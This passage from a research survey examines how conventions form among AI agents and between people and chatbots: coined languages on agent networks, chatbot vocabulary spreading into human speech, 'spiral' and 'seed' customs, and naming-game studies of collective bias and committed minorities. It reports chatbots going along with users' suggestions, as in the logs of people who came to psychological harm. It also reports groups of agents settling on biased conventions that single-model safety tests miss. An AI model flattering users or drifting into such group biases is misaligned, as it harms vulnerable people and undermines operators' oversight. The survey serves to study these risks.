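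The difference between Moltbook and Emergence World is roughly what signalling theory would predict. In Emergence World, ten agents with memories and reputations met every day for two weeks and could gain or lose from what the others did. They developed phrases that they used thousands of times, apparently without anyone proposing a language. On Moltbook, an agent might answer a stranger once and have nothing at stake. Hundreds of languages were proposed there, but there is little sign that agents adopted them.

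### Owners, human posters and borrowed stories

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes Moltbook as a society without human users. Moltbook is designed that way, but every agent has an owner who can write its instructions. When an agent proposes a language, readers cannot tell from the post alone whether its owner asked it to. If the owner did, the language is neither spontaneous nor unanticipated.

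In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Many of the agents wake on a regular schedule to read and write, and a person who prompts an agent breaks that rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. An agent that posts every four hours has a coefficient of 0. If the gaps are 1, 9, 2 and 4 hours, the average is still four hours but the coefficient is 0.77. Li examined six phenomena that had attracted wide attention and could not trace any of them to a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts whose irregular timing suggests human involvement.

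This is a good reason to distrust the most famous posts, but a weaker reason to distrust the 518 language proposals, most of which were not famous. Timing can also mislead. A regular schedule shows only that nobody prompted the agent at that moment, and its owner may have told it a week earlier to invent a language. An agent that posts irregularly could be responding to events, such as incoming email, rather than to prompts from its owner.

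The influence of fiction and news is harder to rule out than that of owners. Models' training data includes many stories about machines with private languages, as well as coverage of Facebook's negotiation bots, and a social network for AI is an obvious cue for an agent to continue such a story. Researchers could estimate the effect by asking fresh copies of the same models, with no access to Moltbook, to write a post for a network of this kind. If the copies proposed languages about as often as the agents on Moltbook did, interaction between agents would not be needed to explain the proposals. This objection applies less to Emergence World, because a story about rebellious machines is unlikely to suggest "clean null" as a name for a careful negative result.

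## Conventions in people's everyday use of chatbots

People who use chatbots at home or at work may pick up words the chatbot favours, or develop names and rituals over months of conversation, though they rarely set out to agree on a code. The evidence comes from podcasts, published writing, chat logs and individual reports. The main difficulty is distinguishing mutual expectation from one side's influence on the other.

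### Words that chatbots favour

"Delve" is the best-known example. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether people have said it more often since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To find out which words the models favour, they asked several GPT models to polish human texts and compared the vocabulary before and after. "Delve" ranked at or near the top, in a group that included "showcase" and "intricacies".

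A writer can paste such words into an article without adopting them, so the researchers studied speech. The July 2026 version of their study covers 824,634 English podcast episodes. Each episode has at least two speakers, and a program trained on human ratings classified it as unscripted.

They compared "delve" with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other words whose use had matched its own for six years before the release. They left out close synonyms, which people might use less as "delve" spread, and words that the models over- or underuse. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to 44% above the control. None of 100 other words tested in the same way rose as much.

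| Podcasts | Use of "delve" against its control, 13–18 months after the release | In the last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

After the release, 28 of the 36 words that the models favoured most rose relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly. The other 8 fell relative to theirs, 2 of them clearly. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their controls.

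Yakura and colleagues address fairly well the possibility that changes in topic or fashion explain the pattern. More talk about AI would explain why words such as "gpu" and "prompt" became more common, but not "boast" and "meticulous". When the researchers tested 28 earlier months as the starting date, use of the words ChatGPT favours showed no similar acceleration. A fashion that began by coincidence in 2023 could still produce the pattern, but it would have to favour the same words as ChatGPT.

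Scripts are a more serious worry, because the program that judged whether speech was spontaneous was about 90% accurate. If a tenth of the episodes it classified as spontaneous were really scripted, and ChatGPT's help with the scripts made those episodes 5.4 times as likely to contain "delve", they could account for the whole 44% rise (0.9 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 1.44). A 5.4-fold increase is large, but not absurd for text that a chatbot helped to write.

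An experiment with 496 people makes direct influence more plausible. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. This shows that a chatbot can change which words people use for at least a few minutes, but not that the change lasts for months.

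Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a smaller and less even effect in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. They compared 2019–2021 with 2023–2025, using 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI and 87 of their synonyms. Use of the AI-linked words rose moderately overall, while use of the synonyms did not change significantly. "Surpass" rose by 141% and "align" by 37%, but "crucial" fell by 25%. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the other study's figure, but it occurred only about 80 times, too few for a significant result.

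The comparison with synonyms helps rule out a general change in subject, but not in every case. People on technology podcasts now often discuss how to align AI with human values, which could explain the rise of "align" without any influence from ChatGPT's style. Anderson and colleagues also sampled equal numbers of episodes, rather than words, from each podcast. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so his habits may affect the results more after 2022. The larger study removed the podcasts that used "delve" most to check for this problem, and the rise remained.

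### Writing, where the chatbot may be the author

Collections of written text are larger and cover more languages, but it is hard to tell from them whether people's own word use has changed. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of news sentences and compared its endings with the journalists' own. In 100,000 English examples, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. In 24 of the 34 languages, words with similar meanings were among those the model used unusually often.

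For each language, Juzek then tracked the 20 words the model most overused in real news from 2020–2021 to 2023–2024. These words became 15.1% more common on average, while words that the model and the journalists had used about equally often became 4.5% rarer. The results ranged from a rise of 89% in Romanian to a fall of 33% in Persian. Some of the change may come from the mix of websites, which the data do not identify. Many of the words were also already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT. Juzek therefore treats the results as a correlation. They also do not distinguish journalists who picked up a word from journalists who let a chatbot edit their copy.

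Chatbot editing is common enough to make a word more frequent even if people's own habits don't change. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts implies that a language model processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024. If a model made a word ten times as common in the abstracts it processed, and the word's frequency in the rest stayed the same, the word would become 2.2 times as common overall (0.865 + 0.135 × 10). *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found that by 2026, more than 15% of motions in the UK parliament contained at least one AI-generated paragraph. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) examined a collection of students' statistics reports that contained "enhance" 14 times before language models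 and 122 times after, and here too a chatbot may have supplied the word.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) argues that the effect is small because it touches just over a thousand of the tens of millions of distinct words in scientific papers. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of those millions must be names, formulas and other strings that hardly anyone uses, but the general point is reasonable. Mathematical papers showed practically no effect, and the favoured words came and went as developers released new models.

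None of this amounts to a convention between people and chatbots. The chatbot in the experiment used its assigned word whatever the participants said, so the influence ran one way. The meaning of "delve" hasn't changed, only how often people choose it. *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes professionals who said they had picked up chatbot phrases or begun to address colleagues in terse commands that resemble prompts, but these habits aren't conventions with chatbots either.

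People's expectations of one another may have contributed to the later fall in the use of "delve". Once the press had made the word famous as a sign of AI, speakers had reason to expect that listeners would hear it that way, and to avoid it. Newer GPT models also use the word less, which may be another cause. Avoiding the word is a burden for people who never got it from a chatbot. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) recounts that some commentators trace the chatbots' use of "delve" to the African English of workers who helped train the models. If they are right, some African speakers now sound like ChatGPT because it picked up their usage.

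### How people phrase their requests

Chat logs are better for studying mutual adaptation because they show both sides of the conversation. The most useful public collection is WildChat, which contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT's models that people agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 of these users through 139,535 sessions. It separated what each opening message asked for from how the user phrased it, such as "Please..." or "I need...". Users kept trying new kinds of task, but most settled on two to four ways of asking within about five sessions. The fitted curves imply that after 20 sessions a regular user had tried about 14 kinds of task but only 3.5 kinds of phrasing. Users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared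 with 2.5% for everyone else.

Different users did not converge on the same phrasing. Arbitrary conventions or personal habits could both produce this variation, but habit is the better explanation here. ChatGPT would have interpreted the request correctly with or without "please", and it had no basis for predicting one phrasing over another because it began each session with no record of the user's earlier sessions.

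When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, however, they began to vary their phrasing again. This resembles a partner swap and suggests that people attach some of their habits to a particular model, though they may also have been curious about what the new one could do. Zhu and colleagues identified users by anonymised internet addresses, so some "users" may be whole households. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports similarly persistent habits in WildChat but warns that WildChat's users differ from those of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and may not be typical.

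The chatbot does most of the adapting within a conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* measured how much more likely a reply was to contain a given noun when the previous message had contained it. The average increase was 44 percentage points for ChatGPT and 14 for users replying to it. The users' figure was only slightly higher than the 10 to 13 points in conversations between people. Part of ChatGPT's figure reflects its role, since an answer to a question about a car has to mention the car. The figures also showed no consistent trend over the course of a conversation in the eight languages tested. They might be expected to rise if the two sides were building up a shared vocabulary.

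### Private names and routines

Averages over thousands of users would not show a joke shared by one person and one chatbot. *Private Etymology* (Ueno, 2026) gives an invented example in which a chatbot responds to an absurd mishap with "That cannot be helped" and a raccoon emoji. The user likes this and sends the raccoon alone after the next mishap. Eventually the emoji means that nobody is to blame, that the situation is mildly exasperating, and that the two have dealt with something like it before.

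Ueno sensibly adds that a symbol counts as shared only if both sides take it up, not just because the AI produced or defined it. By that standard, the raccoon is a convention, because another animal would have worked as well and each side's use of it depends on the other's.

Many routines in people's accounts of AI companions are not conventions, because they don't solve a coordination problem. One person interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) described having coffee with their companions, checking in around lunch and spending the evening together. In David Lewis's example of two people who meet every week without making an appointment, both have to arrive at the same time. But a chatbot answers at any hour, so nothing would go wrong if the user came at three instead of noon.

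### Spirals, seeds and glyphs

The most discussed reports of shared symbols come from Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and described a recurring pattern. A user, most often of OpenAI's GPT-4o, reports that the chatbot has "awakened" as a character with its own name. The two begin to post together as a "dyad" and end their messages with a string of symbols and a title. Their posts constantly mention spirals and recursion. An alchemical sign for fire stands for the AI's self-awareness, and the user may become its "Flamebearer".

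Users also pass text to each other. "Seeds" are short prompts supposed to awaken a similar character in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" are longer files that describe a particular character so that it can reappear in a new conversation or on another company's model.

The essay is a valuable collection of cases and documents customs that developers probably did not plan. It cannot show how common they are, because Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern and saw only what people chose to post, much of which a chatbot had written. The essay lists heavy cannabis use and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but it has no comparison group to show whether these are more common among these users than among other Reddit users. Its central comparison likens the characters to parasites. One commenter offered a simpler explanation, that people who believe they are helping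 a sentient being have ordinary reasons to spread its messages.

The similarity of the cases is weak evidence that users and chatbots developed private conventions. Lopez argues that the themes arose independently, because some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts. If so, the spiral probably came from the model, since users who each worked out an arbitrary symbol with a chatbot should have ended up with different ones. Copies of Claude talking in pairs, with no task and no user, had also drifted towards spiritual language, and one pair towards spirals. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) also describes a convergence on spirals, mirrors and portals, but it adds little independent support because it cites Lopez for the spiral's importance.

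Seeds fit the same explanation. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT running GPT-5 and judged that about half produced the right sort of character. If a model responds to a seed without any shared history, the response must come from its training and the text of the prompt. To show that the seeds had any special effect, Lopez would have needed to try other mystical prompts and have someone judge the replies without knowing which prompts had produced them.

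Lopez also tested whether messages made of emoji and other symbols, which users call glyphs, carried any meaning. Several models translated one message without seeing its context. Most found something about freedom of thought, connection and repair, though their versions differed widely, and Claude Sonnet 4 denied that it meant anything. Lopez concludes that the message conveyed something, but poorly. Even this goes further than the evidence, because nobody had recorded the intended meaning beforehand. The agreement shows that models interpret a picture of a broken chain in similar ways, as most people would.

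Some of the vocabulary is probably a convention among people rather than between people and chatbots. Members of these forums can use "dyad" or "seed" without explanation because they expect other members to know the words.

### Chat logs from users who came to harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined full conversations, which Lopez mostly lacked. Their 391,562 messages came from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Six of the 19 logs contained verbal or behavioural rituals. Some users devised coded messages to check at the start of a new session that they had reached "their" chatbot.

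Such a check could be a genuine convention, because the user expects a particular answer and treats the chatbot differently if it does not come. But chatbots tend to go along with what users suggest. If a user asks whether the old companion is still there, a fresh copy may say yes without any information about who is asking. The history therefore matters only if a fresh copy would fail the same check.

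The sample cannot show how often ordinary users develop such rituals, because many participants came from a support group and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. A model labelled every message with 28 codes and agreed moderately with human raters (kappa 0.566). The codes cover flattery, romance, delusion and self-harm but not private vocabulary, so the evidence on rituals comes from the researchers' own reading. Moore and colleagues also describe customs that people developed while unwell, but a shared nickname or joke can have nothing to do with delusion.

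### What carries a habit into the next session

If a chatbot has no stored memory, a private name survives into the next conversation only if the user supplies the history. Teenagers who used companion chatbots kept biographies of the characters, saved prompts and copied in old conversations when the chatbot lost track, according to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026). One of the 19 users asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into many conversations, revising it along the way. The chatbot's replies described this as a sign that something new had emerged, but the text the user kept pasting in is a sufficient explanation.

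Memory features do some of this copying automatically. An update on 10 April 2025 allowed ChatGPT to draw on a user's past chats, and some of the users in Lopez's cases credited it with helping their characters persist. But *The Rise of Parasitic AI* dates the surge in cases to the start of April, before the update, and gives a change to the model on 27 March as the more likely cause. The number of new cases fell in August, when OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o. The timing of the surge and the fall suggests that the model's own tendencies mattered more than its memory in starting these habits, though memory may have helped to keep them going.

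Memory can also save the wrong information. Ueno points out that most systems store facts and preferences but not how an expression acquired its meaning. After the raccoon joke, a system might save the note "likes raccoons" and, in the next session, answer a lone raccoon emoji with facts about wildlife. A fuller note would record what the symbol means, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it and when they last used it.

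Ueno has built a small prototype that displays a user's current symbols on an Apple Watch. A language model sorts the evidence from the conversation, and code with fixed rules determines whether to update a symbol, so the chatbot cannot establish one just by proposing it. The prototype covers only this step, and Ueno has not yet tested whether people and chatbots reuse such symbols successfully over weeks or months.

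A stored note can turn a user's habit into a mutual convention. If the note explains what the user means by the raccoon emoji, the chatbot's reply depends on its history with the user, and the user can rely on that. Researchers could test whether the reply depends on the note by editing the note to say that the raccoon means good news and then sending the emoji alone.

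## Whether tests of one model predict what a group will do

Developers usually test a language model on its own, with set prompts and no partner that adapts to its answers. The main way to find out whether such tests can predict a group's conventions is the naming game, in which randomly paired players earn points for choosing the same name. The game is simple enough for researchers to compare how one model chooses with what a group of its copies settles on.

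### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with groups of 24 copies of a model. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt showed both players' choices and the points from its last five interactions. The program shuffled the list of letters every time.

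The prompt described a game between two players and asked what Player 1 should do to earn the most points. It did not mention a group, so the agents had no instruction to reach a general agreement. Matches were rare at first, as expected with ten letters to choose from. But groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all agreed on a letter within 15 population rounds, a measure of time adjusted for group size. Groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups with 26 options.

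One would expect this from Lewis's account of convention, since any letter that gets slightly ahead becomes a better choice for everyone. Which letters won was more surprising.

### A bias that first choices don't show

Some of the ten letters won much more often than others, whereas each would have won about one run in ten if all were equally likely to win. The favourites also differed between models. This may be because a single copy of the model already prefers certain letters. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, those with no history overwhelmingly chose "A", and their groups settled on "A" too, so a test of one model would have correctly predicted the group's choice.

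With the list of ten letters, which did not include "A", copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference in their first choices, but their groups still favoured some letters. This is collective bias, a group's tendency to settle on one option more often than expected from its members' initial choices.

To find the source, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to "Q" and "M". With no history, Llama 3.1 chose "M" in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, too close to half to count as a preference. Its second choices were also balanced overall. But it picked "M" in 56.3% of its third choices. The table shows how often it chose the letter its latest partner had just used.

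| Agent's first two interactions | Chose "M" after the partner's "M" | Chose "Q" after the partner's "Q" |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, then mismatch | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Mismatch, then match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Match, then mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Match, then match | 99.9% | 98.9% |

A model that treated the letters alike would have the same figure in both columns, but Llama 3.1 was more likely to follow a partner to "M" than to "Q", especially after two mismatches. This difference cannot appear until an agent has a history, so a test of first choices would miss it. In a group, every extra "M" also enters another agent's memory and makes the next "M" more likely.

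The bias also appeared when the names were random six-character strings, so it does not depend on familiar letters. The researchers had chosen these strings because a model with no history was almost exactly neutral between them. A version of Llama 3.1 without the training that turns a model into a chatbot had a similar bias, so the bias does not seem to come only from that training.

### How many dissenters it takes

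Once a group agrees on a name, a committed minority of agents that always use another name, whatever their partners do, may be able to change it. Experiments with people suggest that such a minority succeeds when it makes up about 25% of a group, and estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%.

For language models, the range was much wider. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that a committed minority of 2%, one agent in a group of 48, was enough to overturn one convention among copies of Llama 3. At the other extreme, Llama 2 needed 67%. The share needed depended heavily on whether the group had settled on the stronger name, the one that new groups usually choose, or on the weaker one. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker name even without committed agents.

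Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured the same thing for four models in simulated groups of 10,000 agents. The agents chose between two words, and the team tested eleven pairs. These are the median shares of committed agents needed when any agent could meet any other:

| Model | To overturn the weaker word | To overturn the stronger word |
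|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 16.6% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 26.2% | 28.8% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 23.0% | 43.5% |

The medians leave out conventions that collapsed without any committed agents. For Llama 3.1, the two figures differ roughly a hundredfold, yet a group that agrees on the weaker word looks the same as one that agrees on the stronger word until a member dissents. Seeing a team of agents communicate consistently therefore tells an operator little about how easily one newcomer that communicates differently could change the team's conventions.

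### Do the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the original study. One is that the program itself produces some of the result. After a match, its code reduces an agent's list of names to the one that matched, so it is trivial that the agent uses that name again.

Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that this rule is a standard part of the game, but a later experiment gives a better answer. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, let agents choose from all ten letters every time and gave them only a record of recent interactions. In the condition where agents agreed most, they matched 99.6% of the time by the end, so agents evidently don't need the rule to coordinate.

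The other, more serious objection is that the agents may be repeating material about coordination games from their training data. Scientists have written a great deal about these games, and the training data probably includes this work. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules and asked whether the rules resembled any known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and what the likely outcome was. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating the successful choice as the best move, though fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

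In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models whether they thought they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. This matters because repeating a successful choice is good advice with a single partner but can prevent agreement in a group, where different pairs start with different letters. The agents did not follow this advice strictly. When Llama 3.1 had matched on "M" and then met a partner who chose "Q", it switched to "Q" 84% of the time.

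The reply also points out that committed minorities could overturn a consensus, which should not happen if the agents were following a script in which everyone keeps the winning name. But the models may still have recalled a simpler, general rule from human writing, such as "choose what your recent partners chose". A group that follows this rule can reach a consensus, and a committed minority can later overturn it.

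Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that a rule of this kind describes the agents' choices well, and better than a rule based on which letters had earned them the most. If b is the share of an agent's remembered partners who chose a letter, the expected payoff from choosing that letter is 100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50. An agent that remembers three partners choosing "R" and two choosing "P" would expect 40 points from "R" and 10 from "P", so it should choose "R".

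The result would still be a convention if the models had learned the rule from text. People also bring knowledge of coordination to such games, and Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students reached the theoretical solution more often than others. Their objection does weaken the claim that the agents spontaneously worked out how to coordinate, and is a good reason not to treat the groups as a model of human society. Asking the models about the game cannot show how much they relied on recall, because a model may be able to name a theory without having used it to play.

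The finding of collective bias holds up best in the dispute. The partner-copying rule treats all letters alike, so it cannot explain why Llama 3.1 favoured "M" over "Q" or why other models favoured other letters. The models would not have learned these preferences from textbooks on coordination games either.

### What changes as the group grows

The same team then varied the number of agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). Because running thousands of copies of a model at once is expensive, they used simulated agents instead. With two words and a memory of up to five interactions, an agent has (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 possible memory states. For each state, the researchers read off the model's probability of choosing each word, and the simulated agents drew their choices from these probabilities.

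The team studied four models and eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". Interaction changed the models' preferences in three ways:

- It could amplify an existing preference.
- It could create one where single agents were neutral. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups favoured "African".
- It could reverse one. A single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", while groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

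A majority vote illustrates the first effect in simplified form. Suppose each voter independently has a 52% chance of choosing option A. Option A then wins about 66% of the time with 101 voters, 90% with 1,001 and over 99.9% with 10,001. Chance affects the result less as the number of voters grows, so a preference too small to notice in one voter can decide the outcome in a large group.

The voters in this example do not influence one another, however, and a vote can only amplify a preference they already have. If each had a 50% chance of choosing A, A would win half the votes whatever the size of the group. In the naming game, GPT-4o's groups moved from near balance to certainty:

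| Number of agents | Runs in which GPT-4o's groups settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In small groups, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most agents' memories. Larger groups take longer to agree, so small asymmetries in how agents respond to their histories have more time to add up. Flint and colleagues found that above a certain size, every group that reached consensus chose the same word. This size ranged from 2 agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall" to around 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Large groups of Llama 3.1 never agreed on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more".

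The models' first choices did not reliably predict even the direction of a group's bias. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his". Testing one small group would not have been much more reliable, since five copies of Llama 3.1 would not have shown the reversal that appeared with six.

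Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning only that a group's choice differs from its members' preferences, not that it conflicts with human values. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the particular words and thresholds may not apply to current models. The bias also grew in a version where agents gave short reasons for their choices, so its growth does not seem to depend on agents exchanging a single word.

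### When there is only one possible outcome

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, ask when a regularity of this kind counts as a norm. They propose three tests that don't depend on what is going on inside the agents:

- **Regularity:** the agents' behaviour becomes more alike.
- **Social maintenance:** the regularity depends, or once depended, on the agents' power to reward or penalise each other. Researchers can test this by removing that power.
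- **Multiple equilibria:** the same kind of group, under similar conditions, sometimes settles on something else.

The third test excludes cases such as the race among trading firms to react fastest. The firms influence one another, but every such market ends up as fast as technology allows. The choice of which side of the road to drive on passes the test, because different countries settled on different sides.

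Anagnou and Salge conclude that the original naming game passes all three tests, though it passes the third only weakly because some letters win so often. It fails the third test in groups large enough that one word always wins. On their account, a group of 50 agents might have a norm while a group of 50,000 with the same model, words and rules does not.

This is stricter than Lewis's definition of a convention, which requires only that another regularity could have served the same purpose. GPT-4o's weaker words usually meet Lewis's condition, even if large groups never find them by themselves, because a group that starts with one will keep it unless about 10% of its members are committed to the other word. But Passaro and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 groups started with "short", the consensus dissolved without any committed agents, so "tall" had no real alternative. A researcher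 could not tell these cases apart from the final agreement alone, but could by starting a group with the losing word.

Anagnou and Salge also object that the researchers told agents they would gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch, payoffs under which theory already predicts conventions. The game therefore shows that models can sustain a convention when they have a stated reason to, but not which conventions they would form without one. An agent that buys supplies for a company may have instructions to "get a good deal" and training that inclines it to help the seller, with no score for either. Conventions among such agents would depend on how much weight they give each aim, which the naming game cannot measure.

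By the same reasoning, the agreement in these experiments was anticipated, because the researchers had rewarded it. The collective bias comes closer to being unanticipated, since the researchers had not asked for any particular letter and the bias was hard to predict from the models' first choices.

### Who meets whom

In most groups of agents at work, not every agent can talk to every other. For example, one agent may assign tasks to dozens of others that never contact each other. To test the effect of such structures, Passaro and colleagues placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on different networks, using the probabilities that Flint and colleagues had measured. In one network, every agent could meet every other. In another, each had four fixed neighbours. In two more, the number of neighbours varied from agent to agent, and one of these had pronounced hubs, agents with far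 more connections than average.

Agreement was usually slower when agents had few neighbours. Groups of QwQ agents took up to 12 times as long to agree when each agent had four neighbours as in the fully connected network, but never more than 1.8 times as long when each had 16. For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached consensus, the same word won on every network.

Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When the choice was between "she" and "he", fully connected groups of 1,000 agents chose "she" in 95% of runs, and larger groups always did. When each agent had four neighbours, groups chose "he" in 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all runs with 100,000. Larger groups were more predictable on both networks, but they favoured a different pronoun on each.

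A network can also make agreement possible. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents never settled on "young" or "old" when any two agents could interact, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. The groups failed again when the program reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, so the agents needed to keep the same partners, not just have few of them.

The position of committed agents mattered even more. On the network with pronounced hubs, the median share needed to overturn a convention was 3% if the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they occupied the least connected positions. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, randomly placed minorities also succeeded more easily when each agent had four neighbours than in the fully connected group. With Phi-4, the share needed to overturn the weaker word fell from 26.2% to 10.2%. A safety test in which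 any agent could meet any other would therefore have made these groups look more stable than they were. Llama 3.1's stronger words, however, were harder to overturn on the four-neighbour network.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment complements the simulations because it used live agents. Sixteen copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash each had three neighbours and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Many groups ended up with several conventions. Neighbours usually used the same letter, but agents on opposite sides of the network used different ones. Agents that linked two clusters did worst, because their partners used different letters from one another. An operator who measured only how often messages succeeded could easily mistake several local conventions for a single shared one.

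Longer memory mostly made coordination worse. On networks with little clustering, neighbours matched 99.6% of the time with a memory of two interactions and 85.2% with a memory of ten, probably because agents held on to outdated evidence. On clustered networks, longer memory made groups settle sooner, but on more competing letters. The effect of memory on speed therefore depended on the network, so a test that varied only memory or only the network would have been misleading about the other.

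### What a test of one model leaves out

In a standard evaluation, the next prompt is the same whatever the model answers, whereas in a conversation the model and its partner each adjust to the other's replies. A convention consists of this mutual adjustment, so it cannot form when only one side adjusts. The outcome also depends on the partner. In the experiment with ambiguous figures, GPT-5 did far better with a copy of itself than with people, so no single score could have predicted both results.

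Evaluations also tend to start afresh with each question. This makes the results easier to compare, but it removes the history in which a shorthand or a collective bias develops. Llama 3.1's preference for "M" did not show in its first choice but was clear by its third. A code like the one in the alien rescue game, which took several rounds and a review stage to develop, would not appear.

A shared store doesn't help a model working alone, because nobody else has left anything in it. Adding one can have a large effect when models work together. Gemini 4 Argon ranked third at predicting hidden functions in isolation but first with a message board, so a company choosing by solo scores would have picked a different model.

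Many conventions also have no single right answer for a benchmark to test. "Q" and "M" are both correct as long as the partner agrees. Two teams of agents could each score perfectly on their own work and still misunderstand each other when an operator combines them, if each team uses "checked" in a different sense.

The mixture of models matters too, though the evidence is thinner. Flint and colleagues used groups of identical copies and left mixed groups to future work. Other experiments suggest that groups of copies may be a poor guide to mixed groups. GPT-5.2 misread a light signal that Gemini 3 Pro used successfully with its own copy, and weaker models learned codes from stronger ones that they could not have invented themselves. Tests of a weaker model, alone or with its copies, would not show that it might later use such a code.

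### Predicting a group from one model

Measurements of a single model can still be useful. Flint and colleagues discovered most of their group effects by measuring one copy of a model at a time and simulating the rest. Quadir therefore overstates the problem in a university press release about the study of group size, writing that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal" undesirable group outcomes.

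In a preprint of the study, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) also checked that the shortcut worked. They gave Phi-4 every possible memory of three interactions with the words "his" and "her", and compared the probabilities they had extracted with 1,000 actual answers for each memory. The two differed significantly in 4 of 64 cases, and about three such differences would be expected by chance at the 5% significance level. They also ran live groups of Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 with three pairs of words, and the groups' choices closely matched the simulations at each group size tested.

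De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, had similar success with opinions. Each agent saw what all the others currently thought and chose one of two positions, with no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers first measured how a model's choice depended on the balance of opinion. If m is the share of agents who hold position A minus the share who hold B, the probability of choosing A was close to

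P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

for nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of positions. Here, β is the strength of the model's tendency to follow the majority, and h is its own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the probability rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses A 60% of the time, but one that sees 70% of the others holding B chooses A only 23% of the time. In a large group, the formula predicts that if more than about 60% of the agents start with B, B's share will rise to about 97% and stay there for a long time, even though every agent leans towards A. If h were 0.3, an agent would choose A 77% of the time at an even split, and no majority for B would last. Asking one agent for its opinion would show a preference for A in both cases, so finding out which group can get stuck on B requires measuring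 an agent's choices across the whole range of splits.

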